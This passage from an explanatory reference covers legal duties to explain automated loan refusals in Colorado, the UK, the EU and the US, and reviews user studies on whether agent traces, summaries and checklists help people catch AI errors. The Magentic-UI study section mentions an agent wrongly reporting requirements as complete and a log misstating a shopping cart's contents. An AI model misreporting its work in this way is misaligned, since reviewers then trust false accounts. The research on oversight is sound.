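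Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision in areas that include lending. CFO Dive reports that an organisation has 30 days after an adverse decision to describe the technology's role and make other disclosures. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* also lists duties on notice, record-keeping and human review. Organisations must keep the records for three years, according to the news aggregator Particle News, and the state's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt detailed rules. Those rules will affect how specific a lender's description has to be.

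A description of the tool's role can be less informative than a reason. "An AI agent reviewed your credit file and refused the loan" describes the agent's role but doesn't give a reason for the refusal, such as the applicant's debts. A Colorado lender that gave this description would still have to give the applicant the principal reasons required by federal law.

### The United Kingdom's safeguards and guidance

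The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covered automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. These have been in force since 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A lender can now more easily let software refuse loans by itself, but it must tell applicants about such decisions, provide human intervention and let applicants contest the outcome.

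On 31 March 2026, the ICO opened a consultation on guidance for the new rules, and its impact assessment from May (ICO, 2026) still describes that guidance as a draft. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the ICO calls in the draft for clear, meaningful explanations and treats explainability as a legal requirement even for complex models. The draft can show how the ICO interprets the law, but the binding duties come from the legislation.

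The ICO's older guidance on explaining AI decisions, written with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, is more practical and detailed. It describes six kinds of explanation: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it, how the organisation kept it fair, how reliable and safe the system is, and what effects it may have. The ICO put this guidance under review after the 2025 Act. It was never a statutory code, so a lender can use it as a checklist but doesn't break the law merely by leaving out one of the six.

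### Records that would satisfy each rule

The levels in the table below are this reference's levels 0 to 4, not Canada's impact levels. A rule may also require information about the system in general, which none of these levels covers.

| Rule | Record to keep | What the applicant must receive | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive, for a federal loan programme | Documented decisions; a level 1 record would help | Level 2, with the principal factors and the officers' role | In force |
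| GDPR and C-203/22 | No specific log of each run | Level 2, saying which data counted and how | In force |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Level 1 | Nothing | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for the lender | Nothing | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No specific log | Level 2, with the system's role | Depends on Article 113 |
| US Regulation B | Application file and notice | Level 2, with the principal reasons | In force |
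| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Records for three years | The tool's role and other disclosures | From 1 January 2027 |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | No specific log of each run | Level 2, with a way to contest the decision | In force |

The original refusal letter, a level 0 record, would satisfy none of the duties to explain, even if the lender kept a perfect trace in its own files. A lender could log every model call, chain the entries with fingerprints and comply fully with Article 12 without the applicant learning why the agent refused the loan. An accurate letter could satisfy Regulation B's duty to give reasons even if the lender had no time-ordered trace of the agent's run. The lender would still have to keep the application, the information it used and the notice for 25 months.

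In practice a lender needs the log to write an accurate letter and to defend it afterwards. Using the invented reruns, it could write:

> An AI agent refused your loan application after comparing your credit file with our lending policy. The main reasons were your debt payments, which are 46% of your income, and two missed payments. The agent would probably have approved the application if your debt payments had been 38% of your income and you had missed no payments. You can correct your data, give us your views or ask a person to review the decision.

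The first sentence describes the agent's role, as Article 86 and Colorado law require, and the second gives the principal reasons that American law requires. The second and third together provide much of what the Court of Justice requires. The lender would still have to add each country's required notices and contact details.

The applicant asked for a loan, so the letter should explain why it was not approved. In the reruns, approval became likely only with changes to both the debts and the missed payments, so the missed payments belong in the letter. A letter that mentioned only the debts would probably omit a principal reason.

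### Decision trees in the legal texts

None of these rules requires a lender or department to produce a decision tree. The Canadian draft comes closest, saying that the principal factors could include "a description of the decision tree, scoring or weights of certain factors". These are examples introduced by "such as", so a system without a tree could comply by describing its scores. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Dutch draft also mentions small decision trees, but as an example of models that people can easily understand. Articles 12, 13 and 86 of the AI Act do not require a tree, and neither does Regulation B.

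A small tree that makes the decision is still a convenient way to comply. The lender can read the applicant's path, remove unnecessary tests and state the remaining facts as reasons. Sending the whole tree instead would be risky in the EU. The three-leaf loan tree might be intelligible with a short explanation, but sending a tree with 1,800 tests would be simply handing over an algorithm, which the Court objected to.

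A lender faces a different legal risk if it takes its reasons from a tree that did not make the decision, such as a surrogate tree or one that the agent drew. If that tree leaves out a factor that affected the decision, the letter could breach Regulation B's accuracy requirement.

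## Whether fuller explanations help people

A refusal letter can satisfy every legal duty without helping anyone who reads it. An explanation can help in several ways, and success in one doesn't guarantee success in another:

- satisfaction: the applicant finds the letter clear and helpful
- understanding: the applicant can say which facts led to the refusal
- error detection: a loan officer who reviews the case notices that the agent used another person's credit file
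- ability to contest: the applicant gets the wrong figure corrected and the decision reviewed

Many experiments also measure trust, reading time and mental workload. Trust is hard to interpret by itself, because more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

### Operators who see plans, reasoning and predictions

Much of the older research uses the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model. In a typical experiment, a person directs several unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent that recommends plans. The simplest display shows only the agent's plan. Fuller displays add its reasoning, then its predictions and their uncertainty.

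In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of detail. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because it did not take account of outside information, such as the commander's intent. As the level of detail rose, operators performed better and trusted the agent more, while their workload and response times did not increase. The set-up probably favoured fuller displays, since an operator who can see the agent's reasoning may notice what it left out.

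Other experiments gave less consistent results. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five such studies for Australia's defence department. Operators generally performed better when they could see the agent's reasoning, but in some experiments further information made their performance worse. Response times and workload did not seem to change. Only one study measured situation awareness, which improved when operators saw the agent's reasoning and predictions but not when the display also included uncertainty.

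The effects on trust were contradictory. According to Bhaskara, trust in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues rose only when operators saw information about uncertainty. In another experiment, trust rose when operators saw the agent's reasoning, and adding information about uncertainty did not raise it further. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports similar results from two more studies, where trust increased with transparency but did not increase again when the display included uncertainty.

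In a later study, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 professional ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. A related dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. It concludes that insight into an autonomous system's reasoning is an important condition for supervising it safely.

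Letting people choose what to read may also save time. In the OZCHI collection, Vered and colleagues describe a test with 36 students who planned surveillance missions. An agent recommended two plans, and the students could pick either one or reject both. Students who opened the levels of explanation on demand took about 15% less time than those who had to go through them in a fixed order. They also trusted the agent more (4.04 against 3.66). They scored higher on performance (55% against 51%), but that gap could easily be due to chance, so the extra trust did not clearly come with better decisions.

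### Explanations that make answers more convincing

Language models can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how people respond to such arguments. The researchers gave people who had finished high school eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer. Half the answers were wrong, and most problems were too hard for the participants to solve themselves. Participants earned $0.25 each time they judged correctly whether the AI was right.

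Five groups of 25 people saw different material: the answer alone, the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
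| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest (47.3%) among people who saw only the answer, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust. Traces made people accept more right answers without making them accept more wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four percentage points, while arguments on both sides lowered it by seven. Both changes could be chance, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers.

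People rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model had written it after the answer was given. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer more often (87% of the time, versus 36% when they found it unhelpful) but judged correctly less often (56% versus 67%). If a lender kept the kind of explanation its loan officers rated highest, they might therefore become worse at catching mistakes.

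Earlier work better supports the general concern about over-reliance. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people agree more with an AI's recommendations, right or wrong. Kim and colleagues found the same for language models, but also that sources and visible inconsistencies made people rely less on wrong answers. Sharma and colleagues found that people who saw one explanation at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as faithful ones.

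People's prior opinions also affect whether they trust an explanation. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people step-by-step reasoning with deliberate flaws. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when the reasoning was flawed, and they had particular trouble noticing missing steps. This may be because readers fill in the missing steps themselves. A loan officer who already thinks an applicant is a bad risk might not notice that the agent never checked a payslip.

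### Formats people like and formats that help

A more organised explanation is not always easier to check. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed the same solutions in six formats to 50 people recruited through university classes. The tasks covered arithmetic, factual questions and logic. In one part of the study, they planted a single error in some of the solutions and asked participants to find it.

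| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Planted error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| The majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
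| A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

Participants most often named the series of smaller questions as the best format for locating errors, but it produced the most false alarms. Plain steps did best at both locating errors and avoiding false alarms. The differences in false alarms are weak evidence because each person judged only one solution per format in this part, and the gap between rates of 7.7% and 20.8% amounts to about three false alarms. The differences in locating errors are larger, but may partly come from the wording and length of the solutions.

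The format of an explanation may not matter when the answers are easy to check. *ReTrace* (2025) compared a raw reasoning trace with two visual versions on simple questions with clear answers. People judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw trace, 16 with one visual version and 17 with the other.

### Checking an agent's finished work

In the experiments most relevant to the loan agent, people review a run after it has ended. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three such studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

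In the initial study, participants worked with the agent and could see its plan, the text of its actions, summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six runs, the agent could not find the price for a young visitor and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

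The researchers then compared three shorter displays of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short justification with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. The full trace was always available.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
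| Justification with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it can show a sensible sequence of steps without showing that one of them went wrong. For example, the loan agent's steps of fetching a file, opening the policy and deciding would look just as sensible if it had fetched the wrong person's file. The checklist lists what must be true of the result, so the reader has something to check. However, each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the differences in results.

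In the last study, which was better controlled, twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with the ordinary trace and half with a new display that linked requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary trace and 37 of 48 with the new display. With the new display, they took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer, instead of 271, but they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

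The green check marks may have contributed to this. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as complete received a check mark. Participants could also use the browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) got much better results from reorganising a trace. They gave 20 people ten traces from coding sessions, with one multiple-choice question about each. Half of the traces appeared as ordinary text logs and half in VibeTrace, the researchers' interactive view of an agent's steps. Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace, in an average of 44 seconds, compared with 76% in 100 seconds with the text logs.

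The difference in tasks probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Yan and colleagues asked specific questions about what the agent did, where an error was or what caused it, and supplied possible answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked whether the result was correct, so participants first had to work out what to look for. An engineer investigating a known failure of the loan agent has a task like that of the VibeTrace users. A loan officer approving routine refusals has the harder task of working out what to look for.

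### Approving a plan before the run

Some products ask a person to approve the agent's plan in advance. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who draft plans with agents, use instructions to limit what the agents may do, and test them in isolated environments. This can prevent misunderstandings about the goal. But as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later tool call. The loan officer could approve a good plan, and the agent could still fetch the file of applicant 1074 instead of applicant 1047.

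Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a study by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not lead to appropriate trust. An approval button alone is not evidence that human oversight works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends testing oversight by measuring whether people detect problems and restore a safe state, how well they intervene, how long they take and how much mental effort they need.

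### The time needed to read a trace

In the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants took almost four minutes to check one answer with the ordinary trace. At that rate, checking 10,000 loan refusals would take one person about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks. The new display would save roughly 30 hours. A loan run with three tool calls should be quicker to check than an open-ended web search, but people would still accept many wrong decisions if they checked them no better than these participants did.

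The experiments with unmanned vehicles mostly found no increase in workload, but their agents recommended only a plan or two for each mission. An AI agent's trace can be far longer. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies described the text and screenshots as repetitive and overwhelming. Because the agent was slow, many wanted to do something else while it ran, but they found it hard to return to the run afterward.

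Outside experiments, people may not read the reasoning trace at all. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped the agent's reasoning or gave up on it because it took too much time or attention. How closely they supervised the agent depended on risk, task complexity, trust and time pressure. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine participants reported reviewing reasoning traces sometimes or often, but the researchers had deliberately chosen people experienced with models that produce them.

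Summaries take less time to read and are easier to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated summaries and explanations written afterward as easier to understand than raw traces from the model DeepSeek-R1. But in the exam experiment, people who saw the summary judged slightly fewer answers correctly than people who saw the full trace.

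### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The cost of checking explains many of these mixed results. Lim and colleagues cite research by Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help only if people can use them to verify the answer. They also cite Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people verify only when it takes little enough effort. Compare two explanations of the loan refusal:

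> The applicant's overall financial position suggests an elevated risk of repayment difficulties.

> Debt payments are 46% of income (credit file, page 2). The limit is 40% (lending policy, version 12).

A loan officer can check the second explanation in under a minute by opening two documents. Checking the first would mean reassessing the whole application, so a busy officer will probably accept it unchecked. The second explanation makes factual errors easier to find, but not hidden reasons for the decision.

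This account fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, and the finding in *Critical or Compliant?* that people overlooked missing steps. Readers can follow a link to check a source, but an explanation that leaves out a step doesn't show that anything is missing. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies asked for displays that showed what the agent had looked for and failed to find, and which other routes it could have taken. A record of the loan decision could likewise list "payslip: not found" next to the evidence the agent used.

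### Showing the agent's confidence

Readers can use a confidence figure to see which decisions deserve more attention, but not what is wrong with them. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, summarised by Palod and colleagues, showing people confidence scores made their trust better match the AI's accuracy but did not make their decisions more accurate. People could not tell right answers from wrong ones when both had the same score.

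In the loan example from the section on confidence estimates, a loan officer who sees a confidence of 0.6 knows to be careful. But the 58 right decisions and the 42 wrong ones all have that same score, so the officer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

Leaving out how confident a model is can also mislead people. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimate a language model's accuracy when they see its default explanations. One participant in the last Magentic-UI study said that a check mark made the agent seem completely certain. Making people more suspicious is not enough. In research by Bo and colleagues, measures against over-reliance reduced it but did not make people better at relying on the advice only when it was right.

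### What the reader already knows

In the exam experiment, people who said they immediately knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80% of the time when they saw only its answer, and 64% of the time when they also saw its reasoning trace. This comparison is especially uncertain because few participants immediately knew any answers, but it is plausible that experts gain little from an explanation and may abandon a correct view because of it. The trace seemed to help people who could not solve the problem, who judged the AI correctly 47% of the time without it and 59% of the time with it.

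Rosenfeld and Richardson consider raw reasoning traces more suitable for debugging than for other uses, because following them requires understanding the system as its designer does. Most participants in the agent studies were developers, technology workers or students with some experience of agents, so the results may be a fair guide to how an engineer would read the loan agent's trace. A refused applicant has less technical knowledge but knows their own debts and income better than anyone at the lender, and might immediately spot a wrong figure in a short letter.

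### Using an explanation to contest a decision

None of the experiments described here measured whether people could contest a decision. To do so, an applicant needs to find the error and also know where the wrong figure came from, who can correct it and how to ask for a review.

For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about how they would use AI recommendations on drug doses or course placements. The participants described 60 actions based on 12 categories of information. Some actions took place within the system, such as requesting more information about it, and others outside it, such as calling a pharmacist or speaking to a child's caregiver. Some only changed what the participant thought. When asked what they would do with a list of the model's variables, one doctor answered, "I think I would trust the application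 more."

Mansi and colleagues suggest that developers state which action each piece of information should support, then test whether people take that action. The interviews covered professionals who use such systems, not the patients and students affected by them. A direct test for loans could give volunteers refusal letters based on another person's debts and count how many volunteers find the error, request a correction and supply the right evidence. A letter that readers rated as satisfying might still do badly on that test.

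### Which levels the experiments compare

The experiments cover only part of the range from level 0 to level 4. The displays for vehicle operators do not match these levels exactly, because they describe plans that a person has not yet approved.

| What the researchers compared | Experiments | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (level 0) with reasons in words (level 2) | Palod and colleagues | More right answers accepted; little clear change for wrong ones |
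| Different formats for reasons (level 2) | Lim and colleagues | Plain steps were easiest to check, though not the most popular |
| Different displays of actions and reasoning (levels 1 and 2) | Yan and colleagues; Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Faster checking; large gains in accuracy only on specific questions |
| A plan alone with added reasoning, predictions and uncertainty | Mercado and colleagues; studies reviewed by Bhaskara | Reasoning usually helped; uncertainty had mixed effects |

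None of these experiments isolates the effect of adding reasons to a record of actions, so they cannot show whether a loan officer would catch more errors with the agent's reasoning than with its tool calls and results alone. They also do not compare a structured decision record (level 3) with a short written reason. The list of requirements and assumptions in the Magentic-UI studies is the closest to a structured record, but it had no field for confidence or rejected alternatives.

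None of the studies discussed here compared explicit decision trees (level 4) with other kinds of explanation. The studies of tree size in the section on decision trees compared trees with other trees, and the study of belief-desire-intention agents compared explanations in words. A lender that wants to know whether applicants would do better with a three-leaf tree than with two sentences of reasons would have to test both, and should include some refusals it knows are wrong.
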